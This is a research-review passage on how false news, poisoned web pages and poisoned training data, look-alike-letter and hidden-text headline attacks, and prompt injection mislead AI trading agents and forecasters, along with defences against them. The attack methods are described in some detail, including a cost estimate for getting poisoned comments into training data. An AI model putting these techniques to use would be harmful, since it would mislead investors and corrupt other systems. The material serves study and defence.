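False news could also cause a bank run, in which so many customers withdraw their money that even a sound bank may run short of cash. Regulators have worried more about this since customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours in 2023, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). That bank had real losses and mostly uninsured deposits, so the case shows how fast a run can happen but not whether a false story alone could cause one.

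The research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed 500 people in the UK AI-generated claims that customers' money wasn't safe. Afterwards, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% said somewhat likely, Tech Monitor reports. From these answers, the two companies projected that 1,000 advertisements would lead at least 405 people to withdraw about £3.3 million in total, based on an average balance of £8,267.

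The projection assumes that everyone who said they would move their money would do it, but many surely wouldn't once they had to open a banking app, choose another bank and transfer their savings. People also pay less attention to an advertisement on a phone than to a claim in a survey. And an £8,267 balance is far below the limit of British deposit insurance, so most customers would have little reason to hurry. The poll is decent evidence that such messages alarm people, but a poor basis for estimating withdrawals.

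### False pages in search results

A company's AI assistant can pick up false information when an employee asks about a supplier, a product or a piece of news. If the assistant searches the web, it retrieves a few pages and writes an answer from them. An attacker only needs to publish a false page that the search engine ranks highly.

Planting false news is easiest where few reliable pages exist, a gap that researchers call a data void. A new supplier's name might be one. Breaking news creates another, because people start searching before reporters have established the facts. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page for each of 56 such topics and put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Their content or a link to it appeared in 31% of answers, and in 42.3% when they used websites that search engines could find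 more easily. The assistants attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they used or cited. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference. But an answer can cite a page without endorsing it, so these rates don't show how often an assistant would mislead its user.

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) saved real search results for 225 products, replaced the leading brand in some pages with an invented one, and counted how often 12 models recommended the invented brand. One altered page at the top of the results misled models in 2% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. A single altered page in any lower position had little effect. Altering the top three pages raised the range to between 13.3% and 73.8%.

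Models resisted altered pages best when they already had information about the market. With three altered pages, they recommended an invented phone or computer brand in 22.8% of cases but an invented restaurant in 81.7%. Questions about small suppliers are similarly exposed, because most models will have as little information about them as about restaurants. Telling commercial models to be sceptical raised the rate of such recommendations by 24 percentage points on average.

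Criminals don't have to write the pages. Luo and Chen note that in March 2026, Chinese state television exposed operators who were paid to plant fake reviews and could get an invented brand into the top recommendations of popular AI assistants within hours.

A firm can't solve the problem just by choosing the model that did best in one of these tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's choice in the study by Chen and colleagues, but Luo and Chen's three altered pages misled it in 49.8% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash did worst in the first test, recommending the attacker's choice in 31.4% of cases, and best in the second, where it was misled in 13.3%. The models in the first test could run further searches and find genuine pages, which may explain part of the reversal. Luo and Chen's main test also used Chinese pages and everyday shopping questions.

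### False pages in training data

Published text can also enter a model's training data and affect its answers even when it doesn't search the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

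The models in this study were trained on the 250 documents to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. That might help a saboteur, but someone who wants to promote a company needs the model to repeat a particular claim in answer to ordinary questions. The study doesn't show that 250 web pages can make a model accept any claim, though people often read it that way.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a way to plant such claims, through automated comments under other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a large public web archive. Software that extracts the text of a page kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters of an open training dataset. Multiplied together, these give the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

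$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible for a program.

Graf and colleagues then trained models on short texts that promoted one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these texts made up 0.001% of the training text, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the promoted company in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. This gap shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3 after the further training that developers normally use to turn a model into an assistant.

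Even this small effect took far more than 250 comments. The model was trained on about 52 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and 0.001% of that is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the study. At a survival rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try commenting on nearly 8 million pages. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them on live websites, where spam filters and moderators would probably have removed many.

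## How far can false news change an automated trading decision?

Researchers can use a simulation to measure how strongly a false report affects a trading program. They run the program on past prices and news, run it again with one item altered or added, and compare the decisions. The simulation places no real orders. The market swings of 2013 and 2025 don't allow this measurement because the public record doesn't show which orders came from programs.

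### Small changes to prices and tweets

Early work applied the idea of adversarial examples to prices. Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, attacked three neural networks that read 25 minutes of price data and predicted whether a stock would rise or fall in the next five minutes. An attacker can study a photograph before altering it, but nobody knows the next prices in advance. The team therefore looked for one fixed pattern of small changes that would work on almost any stretch of prices:

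$$\max_{v}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mathbb{1}[f(x+v) = y] \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert v\rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

Here $X$ is a set of past price records, $f$ is the network, $y$ is the prediction the attacker wants, and $v$ is the pattern, whose size may not exceed $\epsilon$. The team calculated each pattern from 120 records covering three trading days, then tested it on the following six weeks. The patterns changed prices by about 0.02%, or three cents on a $150 share. With a pattern added, the networks predicted a rise in more than 92% of cases on average, although the price rose in only half of them. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. A pattern calculated for one network also worked on the other two, probably because all three shared the code that prepares the data.

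To use such a pattern, an attacker has to control the price feed, by corrupting or hacking the broker or by intercepting the data on its way to the program. Few outsiders can do that. The study measured only predictions, so it doesn't show how much money a trader would have lost.

However, anyone can post a tweet. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three models that predicted price movements from tweets and past prices. Their attacker posted a copy of a genuine tweet with one word replaced by a near-synonym. In one case, changing "filled" to "exercised" in a copied tweet about the mining company BHP switched a model's prediction from up to down.

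An attacker who picked the best tweet and word to alter changed between 12% and 20% of the predictions that had been correct, but finding the best word required knowing the model's internals. Altering words at random changed 4.5% to 11.9%. In a two-year trading simulation, a $10,000 portfolio shrank to about $7,500 without the attack and to about $4,300 with it. Because the strategy lost money even without the attack, a sensible investor would not have kept using it.

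Newer attacks on language models succeed much more often. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 93.4% success rate against financial language models, using fluent text. That figure measures how often a model misjudges text. A trading system combines the model's judgement with prices, thresholds and its current holdings, so a wrong judgement doesn't always change the trade.

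### One day of altered headlines

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, tested a whole trading system. It starts with $1 million and trades ten large American stocks, making at most one decision per stock per day. One neural network forecasts the next day's price. A language model identifies the company in each headline, and FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, rates the headline from −1 (bad news) to 1 (good news). The system then combines the two signals for each stock:

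$$\Sigma_t = w_p\,\Delta_t + w_n\,\bar{s}_t$$

On day $t$, $\Delta_t$ is the forecast price change as a fraction of the current price, and $\bar{s}_t$ is the average news rating over the past seven days. The weights $w_p$ and $w_n$ add up to 1. The system buys if the weighted total exceeds a set threshold, bets on a fall if the total is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds cash. From February 2024 to April 2025, the system earned 19.22% without an attack, while a version that ignored the news earned 7.9%.

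The attacker could alter only the headlines about one stock on one day, and tried two methods. The first, a text-based adversarial example, replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic letters that look identical. Readers don't notice the change, but a computer stores the two alphabets as different characters, so the model may fail to recognise the company. The second, a form of information injection, added a few negative words in web code that a browser doesn't display. A program that reads the raw page still receives these words and treats them as part of the news.

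The look-alike letters worked on 5,957 of 6,012 headlines, or 99.1%. The hidden words switched the system's rating from positive to negative, or the reverse, for about two-thirds of headlines (the paper gives both 65.6% and 67%). For example, the system had nine headlines about the chipmaker Nvidia on 1 August 2024. It normally linked eight of them to the company, but it linked none after the letters were changed. The hidden words changed seven of the nine ratings from positive to negative and made the other two more negative.

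Rizvani and colleagues then repeated the 14-month simulation for each stock and each day with news about it, attacking once per run. The look-alike letters reduced the final return by 3.67 percentage points on average, and the hidden words reduced it by 3.18. The largest loss was 17.7 points, which would have left a return of only about 1.5%. (The paper's abstract calls these annual returns, but the simulation measured the total over 14 months.)

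One day can have such a large effect partly because each news rating counts for a week. Suppose a stock has a steady rating of 0.7 and hidden words push one day's rating to −0.9. The seven-day average drops to about 0.47, which may be enough to prevent a purchase, and stays there until that day leaves the calculation. A missed purchase leaves the system with different holdings and cash, which affects its later trades.

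The same chain of effects makes the largest loss, 17.7 points, hard to interpret. It came from altering Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, near the start of the simulation, and both methods produced exactly the same loss. Changing Nvidia's name in headlines the next day raised the final return by 4.58 points. An ordinary missing headline could also have changed later trades, so the largest loss partly reflects how sensitive the simulation was to small early changes. The average loss is a better guide, though an attacker who can't predict the market won't know which days will hurt the victim.

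The effect also depended on the language model. The table shows the effect of the look-alike letters when Rizvani and colleagues used other models in the same system.

| Model | Company recognised normally | Company recognised under attack | Average change in return, up or down | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 4.5 points | 17.7 points |
| FinGPT | 93.2% | 12.8% | 4.0 points | 16.0 points |
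| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 36.0% | 2.6 points | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 2.0 points | 7.0 points |
| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |

OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers, usually noticed the Cyrillic letters and corrected them, but hidden words still reversed its rating of 40% of headlines. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

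An altered headline could reach an automated trading system intact. Of the four popular programs for collecting web pages that Rizvani and colleagues examined, three leave hidden text in place and none converts look-alike letters by default. An attacker would still have to write the headline, hack the publisher or intercept the feed. Many firms also buy news from data providers, and the researchers consider tampering inside a provider very unlikely.

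The researchers also surveyed people who work in financial technology, mostly at asset managers and hedge funds. They invited 83 people, and 27 replied. Nineteen said that their industry used AI at least somewhat commonly to judge sentiment or trade on news. Fifteen thought it somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, and nine thought it very realistic. Sixteen said that data providers prepare their news. The sample is small, and the researchers chose whom to invite. The answers show that practitioners take the risk seriously, but the question didn't cover whether it had happened to them.

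### False posts to a trading agent

The false item in the study by Wang and Saxena is an ordinary post that people can read too, so the attacker needs no access to anyone else's headlines. The trading agent is a short program that makes a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from 2024, for each decision. It is instructed to follow price trends. It receives a stock's price, technical indicators, the agent's current position, the available money and the news, and it returns an action (buy, sell or hold) and a number of shares.

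Wang and Saxena ran each of 25 false news items ten times on each of 15 American stocks, for a total of 3,750 runs. They ran another 3,000 with prompt injections. An attack counts as a success if it causes any change to the trading action or the number of shares.

| What the attacker added | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A false report of one concrete event | 79.1% |
| An invented set of technical indicators | 64.8% |
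| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A few selected indicators, presented as sufficient | 52.5% |
| A vague claim that opinion has turned | 50.7% |
| **All false information** | **61.7%** |
| **All prompt injections** | **13.8%** |

Of the successful attacks, 95.1% changed the action, and the rest changed the order size by at least 67 shares. Chance explains almost none of these changes, because all 150 repeat runs without a false item produced the original decision.

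In a separate test of 22 false events, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the attacker intended. In most of the other cases, the agent cancelled a planned purchase after bad news but did not sell, which a full success would have required. With vague claims about market opinion, only 52% of the changes went in the intended direction.

### Why did prompt injection do worse?

Wang and Saxena's explanation, which fits the results, is that a prompt injection has to override the agent's trading rules, while false news works within them. They point out that similar prompt injections had succeeded at least 90% of the time against general-purpose models without such a fixed goal.

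The exact size of the gap is less certain. One of the four kinds of prompt injection was designed to misuse the agent's tools, but this agent has none, so that kind couldn't work as intended. Without it, the rate for prompt injection rises to 16.2%. The two categories also overlap a little, because the false-information items with selected indicators were partly instructions to decide on those indicators alone. Leaving those items out would raise the rate for false information to about 64%, so neither correction closes the gap.

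A more persistent attacker might do better than Wang and Saxena, who wrote their prompt injections in advance and didn't refine them against the agent. Results also varied widely between stocks. Prompt injection never changed the decision on four of the 15 stocks, including Apple, but it changed more than half of the decisions on Amazon and Nebius. A firm shouldn't conclude from the 14% average that its agent is safe from prompt injection, especially if the agent can use tools or make payments.

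Both rates are probably too low because the main test put the added text after the news, under a label that marked it as adversarial. For 12 of the strongest false events on three stocks, GPT-4o-mini changed 34% of its decisions when the text appeared this way and 60% when the same text appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the news.

### Sources and urgency

Two of the false reports, each about 30 words long, changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks in every run. One described a chief executive's arrest, and the other described a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue.

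Wang and Saxena then varied the wording of the arrest report. Removing either the mention of investigators or the words that made it sound like breaking news cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the alleged event stayed the same. Describing reports as unconfirmed reduced success rates by 60% to 80%. The agent couldn't check whether any investigators existed, so it was relying on how credible the report sounded, and an attacker can easily add a source and an urgent tone.

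The drop to 0% is striking but rests on little data, because the test used each false report on only one stock, with five runs per wording. Paying attention to a named source is reasonable, since a careful human trader would also give less weight to an arrest report that didn't say who had made the arrest, but the agent was wrong to act on the source without checking it.

The trading system did check whether the news was about the right company. In Wang and Saxena's test, false reports about a different company changed only 7% of its decisions. An attacker therefore has to write a separate post for each stock.

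### What the agent was about to do

The effect of a false item can depend on what the agent would otherwise have decided. On the day of the main test, the agent planned to hold on ten stocks and to buy on five. Invented indicators changed 91% of the hold decisions but only 12% of the buy decisions. Encouraging numbers could give the agent a reason to trade when it had none, but invented indicators rarely outweighed real ones that already supported a purchase. False reports of a concrete event worked in both situations, changing 69% of the hold decisions and all of the buy decisions.

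The ten stocks and the five stocks are different companies, so some of the gap could come from the companies themselves. The agent planned to hold both Microsoft and Amazon, yet false information changed 34% of decisions on Microsoft and 87% on Amazon.

These results also depend on counting an attack as successful only if it changes the agent's decision. An agent that owns no shares and plans to wait may keep waiting after reading bad news, which counts as a failed attack. This probably explains why a false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, while a false report of weak earnings changed 22%. In another test, the agent already owned the stock and was going to sell it. None of the false items changed that decision, but the agent may be no better at recognising false news in that position, and an attacker who wanted it to sell would have got that result anyway.

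### Did the victims lose money?

A changed decision costs money only if the original would have turned out better. Wang and Saxena tested whether false posts lost money by running the agent day by day over two months of past prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of its owner's money and $10,000 of borrowed money. A single false post made little difference. On average, the account ended $30 higher after false good news and $125 higher after false bad news.

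They also simulated campaigns that repeated the false news throughout the period. The table shows how much more or less each account held at the end than it would have without the attack.

| Stock | Repeated good news | Repeated bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | −$783 |
| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
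| Average | +$1,309 | −$309 |

The false good news made the agent buy, and most of these stocks rose, so the average victim made money. Micron accounts for much of that gain, but without it the average gain would still be $590. The victims also took more risk, and the largest fall of an account from its peak grew by 7.9 percentage points on average. In a falling market, the same campaign could have caused heavy losses. The test covered six stocks over two months, so the dollar amounts depend more on that period than on the attack.

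Misleading the agent doesn't automatically make the attacker money. Each false piece of good news led the agent to buy $16,000 to $17,000 of shares. An attacker who had bought shares beforehand could try to sell them at a higher price, but an order that size barely moves a large company's share price. A thousand agents reacting the same way would place about $16 million of orders. The simulation didn't model how the agents' orders affect prices, so it can't show how many agents an attacker would need to mislead to make a profit.

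Rizvani and colleagues found much larger effects from a single day of altered news, but their simulation ran for 14 months. It also averaged news over a week and shared cash among ten stocks, so one changed trade had more time and more ways to affect later trades.

In another experiment, most attacks increased the victim's returns. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that makes small changes to real financial news, such as altering a figure or reversing a cause, and learns from the victim's reactions which kinds of change work best. The victim was an agent with a memory that traded Bitcoin over 60 days in March and April 2023. The program changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.67%), only three more than the best of three other attack methods. The agent earned 22.27% under the new attack, slightly less than the 23.5% it earned without one. Under the three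 other methods it earned between 39.86% and 52.73%.

The attacker in *AutoRedTrader* also has more power than someone who can only post, because it can change the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence. Without that step, the attack still changed 14 decisions, so most of the effect came from the altered news.

The experiment's other main figure is that 69% of the news items the agent retrieved were false. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the figure as the share of false items that reached the agent's decision, which doesn't match the experiment's own definition. Although most of the news it retrieved was false, the agent still made the same decision on 44 of the 60 days.

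### Cheap models and fast decisions

Most of Wang and Saxena's roughly 10,000 test decisions came from GPT-4o-mini, which is far behind today's best models. They argue that a cheap, fast model is the realistic choice, because private investors want low costs and news loses its trading value within seconds or minutes. The cost argument is reasonable, but the speed argument doesn't fit their own two-month simulation. The agent decided once a day and its orders went through at the next market opening, so a slower model would have had plenty of time.

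More than one model has this weakness. When Wang and Saxena placed 12 of the strongest false events among ordinary headlines, the false events changed between 46% and 72% of the decisions made by four models from three companies. The team had chosen those events because they worked against GPT-4o-mini, so the range doesn't show how well an average false post would work.

### When real news competes with the false report

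Wang and Saxena placed a false report among as many as 240 other headlines, and it still changed the agent's decision every time. The other headlines were general market news unrelated to the alleged event, so the test shows only that unrelated news doesn't weaken a false report. A real trader who reads that a chief executive is under arrest may soon see the company deny it, and Wang and Saxena didn't test whether the agent would believe a denial.

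*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) describes a forecasting experiment that comes somewhat closer to real conditions. It tested programs that traders could use to bet on prediction markets. Such a program searches the news for 20 articles, keeps the most relevant, summarises them and estimates the probability of an event. The researchers used 500 questions whose answers were already known and 17.4 million real news articles, to which they added false articles written by a language model. The false articles competed with genuine coverage of the same subject, though the genuine articles didn't necessarily contradict them.

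One false article per question pushed 56% of the forecasts it could have changed to the other side of 50%, for example from "probably not" to "probably". Five articles did this to between 69% and 73% of them. Before the attack, one program estimated a 15% chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025, which did not happen. After reading five false articles, the program raised its estimate to 95%.

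Part of this effect occurs without false content. Simply rerunning one of the programs moved 12% of its forecasts across the line, and adding five balanced articles about the subject moved roughly a quarter of forecasts across it in the two main programs. After subtracting the effect of the balanced articles, Lu and Zhang attribute 46 to 50 percentage points to the false content.

The false articles were effective partly because their author wrote them to suit the question. The programs rated their relevance at 5.8 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.4 for genuine articles. Nearly four of the five articles kept by the program with the strictest relevance filter were false. Strict filtering made the attack slightly more effective because it removed genuine articles more often than false ones.

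These forecasters were weak. They used small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all of them did worse when given real news than a program that always answered 15%, the share of questions whose answer was yes. A better forecaster would estimate more accurately how rarely such events happen and might give a handful of articles less weight.

In Lu and Zhang's test, the false articles moved one program's forecasts by the same amount whether they carried the name of a major news agency or an obscure website. Wang and Saxena's agent, by contrast, ignored the arrest report once it no longer mentioned investigators. This difference may mean that a trading agent pays attention to sources that a forecaster ignores. It could also come from the tests themselves, since Lu and Zhang changed a label on articles of 350 to 500 words, while Wang and Saxena removed words from a 30-word post. Neither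 program could tell whether the source it was given was real.

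## What can stop false news from driving trades?

A trading firm can clean the text before a model reads it, use a better model, check each report against other sources, or limit how much a program may trade on one report. Cleaning removes hidden changes, and better models reject some false claims, but a plainly worded lie often gets past both. Checks and limits work against lies too, though they delay trades or reduce profit when the news is true.

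### Cleaning the text

Rizvani and colleagues wrote a small program that finds Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones and changes them back before the model reads the headline. It defeated their look-alike attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline.

No cleaning program can handle every character substitution. For example, an attacker can replace a lowercase L with a vertical bar. A cleaner that turned every bar into an L would damage genuine headlines, because some news agencies use the bar as a separator. Similarly, a cleaner that removes text marked as hidden in the page's code will miss text that has size zero or is almost the same colour as the background. A firm could turn the page into a picture and read the words from that, but Rizvani and colleagues cite work that found this unreliable too.

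They also want news vendors to record each headline's source and retrieval time, and to keep its raw code and a picture of how it looked to a reader. These records would help an investigator find at what point a headline was altered, but they wouldn't prevent a bad trade. The investigation may never start, though, because a system still looks healthy when it earns a little less than it should.

Other filters try to detect machine-written text by its perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict the words more easily and tends to be low in machine writing. Lu and Zhang set a threshold that wrongly removed 5% of genuine articles, and the filter caught all of their false ones. When they made the writing model choose words more randomly, the filter caught only 31%. Of the forecasts that the remaining false articles could have changed, they still pushed 67% across the 50% line.

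### Do better models help?

Wang and Saxena repeated five of their strongest attacks on three OpenAI models, using five stocks. The table shows how often the decision changed.

| Model | False event | Vague claim about opinion | Invented indicators | Several supposed sources | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
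| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

False events count twice in the average because two of the five attacks used them. According to Wang and Saxena, GPT-4o rejected the invented indicators because they contradicted the real ones in its input. But the input contains nothing the model could check an alleged arrest against.

GPT-5 never acted on the false events for two of the stocks, but it changed between a third and all of its decisions for each of the other three. It also changed its decision more often than either older model when given invented indicators. Each model made only 75 decisions, so the one-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is too small to show a real difference.

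Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested three newer models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares in a company and received an unsourced report that regulators were investigating its accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position.

The team also replayed real hoaxes, including the 2013 Associated Press tweet and the 2023 Pentagon report. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of decisions on these two. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually commenting that the report needed confirmation. But all three models sold every time they were shown a fake press release from 2000, which had wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes. Luna's caution apparently depended on how official the text looked.

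Gemini's answers also show why old hoaxes make a poor test. When the Associated Press tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other answers mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold 96% of the time. It had probably learned about the 2013 incident in training, and that knowledge would not help it recognise a new hoax.

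Newer models may do better, but a firm should test them with false items that look like ordinary news. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the false text was labeled as adversarial, but it changed 46% of its decisions when the same text appeared at the top of the news without the label.

### Cautious settings and teams of agents

Telling an agent to trade cautiously can make false news less likely to change its decisions in some situations. In Wang and Saxena's test on five stocks, false events changed 70% of decisions under an aggressive setting, 55% under a medium one and 28% under a conservative one. Under the conservative setting, they changed no decisions on the three stocks the agent had planned to hold, but still changed 70% of decisions on the two it had planned to buy. Having more unrelated news in the feed does not protect the agent.

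Dividing the work among several agents can help a great deal, depending on how they work together. Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to a trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report separately to a coordinator, who briefs a trader | 9% |
| Three analysts debate for two rounds, then a trader decides | 74% |

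The coordinator compared the false claim with the other analysts' assessments and the real indicators, and gave the trader a more cautious summary. In the debate, the analysts repeated the claim to each other until it looked like a consensus.

A team could seem resistant simply because it rarely trades, so Wang and Saxena also compared each team with its own decisions on ordinary news. On that comparison, the rates were 10% for the coordinator and 84% for the debate. They didn't test a true report of an equally dramatic event, so a coordinator that plays down a false report of an arrest might also play down a true one.

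Teams of agents are also slow. In a test by Wang and Saxena, TradingAgents, a popular multi-agent design, took more than four minutes per decision, by which time the price may already reflect the news.

### Can a filter recognise a lie from its text?

Wang and Saxena argue that a filter that reads only the text can't tell a false report from a true one of the same form. A post saying that investigators have arrested a chief executive could use exactly the same words whether or not the arrest happened, so the filter would have to give the same answer in both cases.

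In practice, false and true reports may differ slightly in wording. If $D(x) = 1$ means that the filter flags text $x$, then

$$\Pr[D(x)=1 \mid \text{false}] - \Pr[D(x)=1 \mid \text{true}] \le d,$$

where $d$ measures how much the wording of the two kinds of report differs. It is 0 if they use the same wordings equally often and 1 if they never share a wording. If $d$ is 0.1, a filter that catches 60% of false reports must also flag at least 50% of true ones.

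The logic is sound, but a filter's usefulness depends on the size of $d$, which Wang and Saxena didn't measure. Their main evidence is that the agent relied on a named source and an urgent tone. Genuine breaking news also has both, so a filter can't just block posts with these features. The perplexity results show that $d$ can be large when an attacker is careless, at least for articles of several hundred words. But $d$ shrinks when the attacker adapts, and a 30-word post contains far fewer clues.

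The argument also covers only filters that judge each item on its own. The limit doesn't apply to a filter that looks up whether the named person runs the company, because that filter uses outside information. Even a filter that can't recognise lies could hold every report of an arrest for checking. As with damage photographs, most of the reports it holds may be genuine, so the harm from stopping them depends on how they are then handled.

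### Checking the source

The strictest check is to trade only on statements that the company has signed or filed, such as a document in the US regulator's EDGAR database. An attacker can't publish a false report of an arrest there with an ordinary social media account. But the company may take hours or days to file anything, and this check also rejects true rumours that haven't been confirmed in a filing. As with signed photographs, a signature proves only who issued the statement, and the issuer may be lying.

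A looser check accepts news only from a list of known publishers. Lu and Zhang kept only articles from the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their collection, which stopped false articles from obscure websites without making the forecasts less accurate. But when they put an approved publisher's name on the same articles, the attack worked as well as it had without the defence, because the program checked only the name, which anyone could type. The check has to use something harder to fake, such as a signed feed or a verified web domain.

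False news can arrive through a genuine channel. The hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed had come through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service. Wang and Saxena conclude that every hoax would probably have passed a check of the source label alone.

### Waiting for confirmation

A second source helps only if it has its own evidence. In the 2025 tariff episode, a program that required confirmation from two well-known outlets would have counted the same report twice, because Reuters took the false claim from CNBC.

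Lu and Zhang tested a way to limit any one article's influence. The program made a separate forecast from each article and took the median, or middle value. With one false article, forecasts crossed the 50% line about as often as they would through random variation. With five, 52% crossed it, compared with 74% without the defence. The program had only about seven forecasts to combine, so the five false articles controlled the median.

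Confirmation also takes time. The Associated Press denied the 2013 tweet after five minutes, but in 2025, 22 minutes passed between the first known X post and CNBC's report of a denial. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the chance $p$ that the report is true. Suppose that selling immediately on a true report avoids a loss of $480, while selling on a false one costs $320 (both figures invented). Waiting is better when

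$$(1-p) \times 320 > p \times 480,$$

which means when $p$ is below 40%. An anonymous post may well fall below that level, while a company's own filing should be far above it. A firm can therefore apply different waiting times to different sources.

### Limiting the order

A firm can also let the program act immediately but limit the size of the trade. In Wang and Saxena's two-month simulation, a false report made an agent with $20,000 to spend buy about $16,000 of shares. If the firm limited trades on unconfirmed news to 10% of the agent's $20,000, the purchase would be $2,000. The program would still trade early on true news, but it would earn much less from it.

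The limit on trade size has to be in ordinary software outside the model, where no text can override it. It also has to cover the total traded, or an attacker could post eight false reports and trigger eight $2,000 purchases. Wang and Saxena expect firms to adopt size limits before most other defences because they need little new infrastructure, but they haven't measured how well such limits work.

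A firm can also limit trades by requiring human approval. A person can telephone the company or notice that no other journalist has the story. This may take minutes, or hours if the news arrives overnight. People can also be fooled, as they were by the false tariff headline. Seers (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, considers it unrealistic to have a human check everything that agents do. A firm could require approval only for large orders based on unconfirmed news, which should be rare enough for someone to check properly.

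### What if 10,000 agents read the same post?

Many agents may read the same post. If 10,000 of them reacted as the agent in Wang and Saxena's simulation did, they would place orders worth

$$10{,}000 \times \$16{,}000 = \$160\text{ million}.$$

Suppose that investors trade $10 billion of a large company's shares on a normal day and $5 million of a small company's (round, invented figures). The agents' orders would equal 1.6% of a day's trading in the large company. If they all arrived within one minute, they would be about six times the usual trading for a minute, which could briefly move the price. For the small company, the orders would equal 32 days of trading, and the agents couldn't buy that many shares near the current price.

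Nobody knows how many agents would react. Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena, so 10,000 agents would be about one in 15. Those agents would all have to follow the same company and have money available. The $16,000 also reflects the size of the account in the simulation and a purchase after good news. After bad news, an agent that can't bet on a fall in the price can sell only what it owns.

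Wang and Saxena simulated such a group in a market for one thinly traded stock priced at $100. Each agent held 300 shares and decided once every four minutes, using the sell rates measured in the tests of the three recent models. Other traders bought when the price fell below the stock's true value. With agents based on DeepSeek, one false headline caused a price fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, in 92% with 200 and in every run with 300. Those 300 agents owned $9 million of shares in total. Without agents, a $12 million sale spread over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%. The agents lowered the price more with fewer shares because each sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived within four minutes.

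The price recovered within minutes, but the agents' owners had already sold cheaply. When there were 400 agents, the owners ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had kept their shares.

The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. When agents decided at different intervals, from one minute to ten, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 caused one in 97%. It also took more agents to crash a stock that was easier to trade. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run.

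### What trading halts do

A trading halt briefly stops purchases and sales so that people can check the news and new buyers can arrive. US exchanges apply a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down to individual stocks. In Wang and Saxena's version, a stock's price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

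The trading-pause rule never triggered in 300 simulated runs with the false headline. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average price fell along with the current price, and the limit based on that average kept moving down. Trading halts also depend only on prices, so they don't distinguish false news from real bad news.

Wang and Saxena then tested controls that a broker or trading firm could add. The table shows how far the price fell below the stock's true value with 400 DeepSeek agents. In the last column, a large sale by someone else started the crash, and there was no false news.

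| Control | False headline | Large outside sale |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Confirmation by a second source | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| A limit on each position, and no trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| A ten-minute freeze after a sudden fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |
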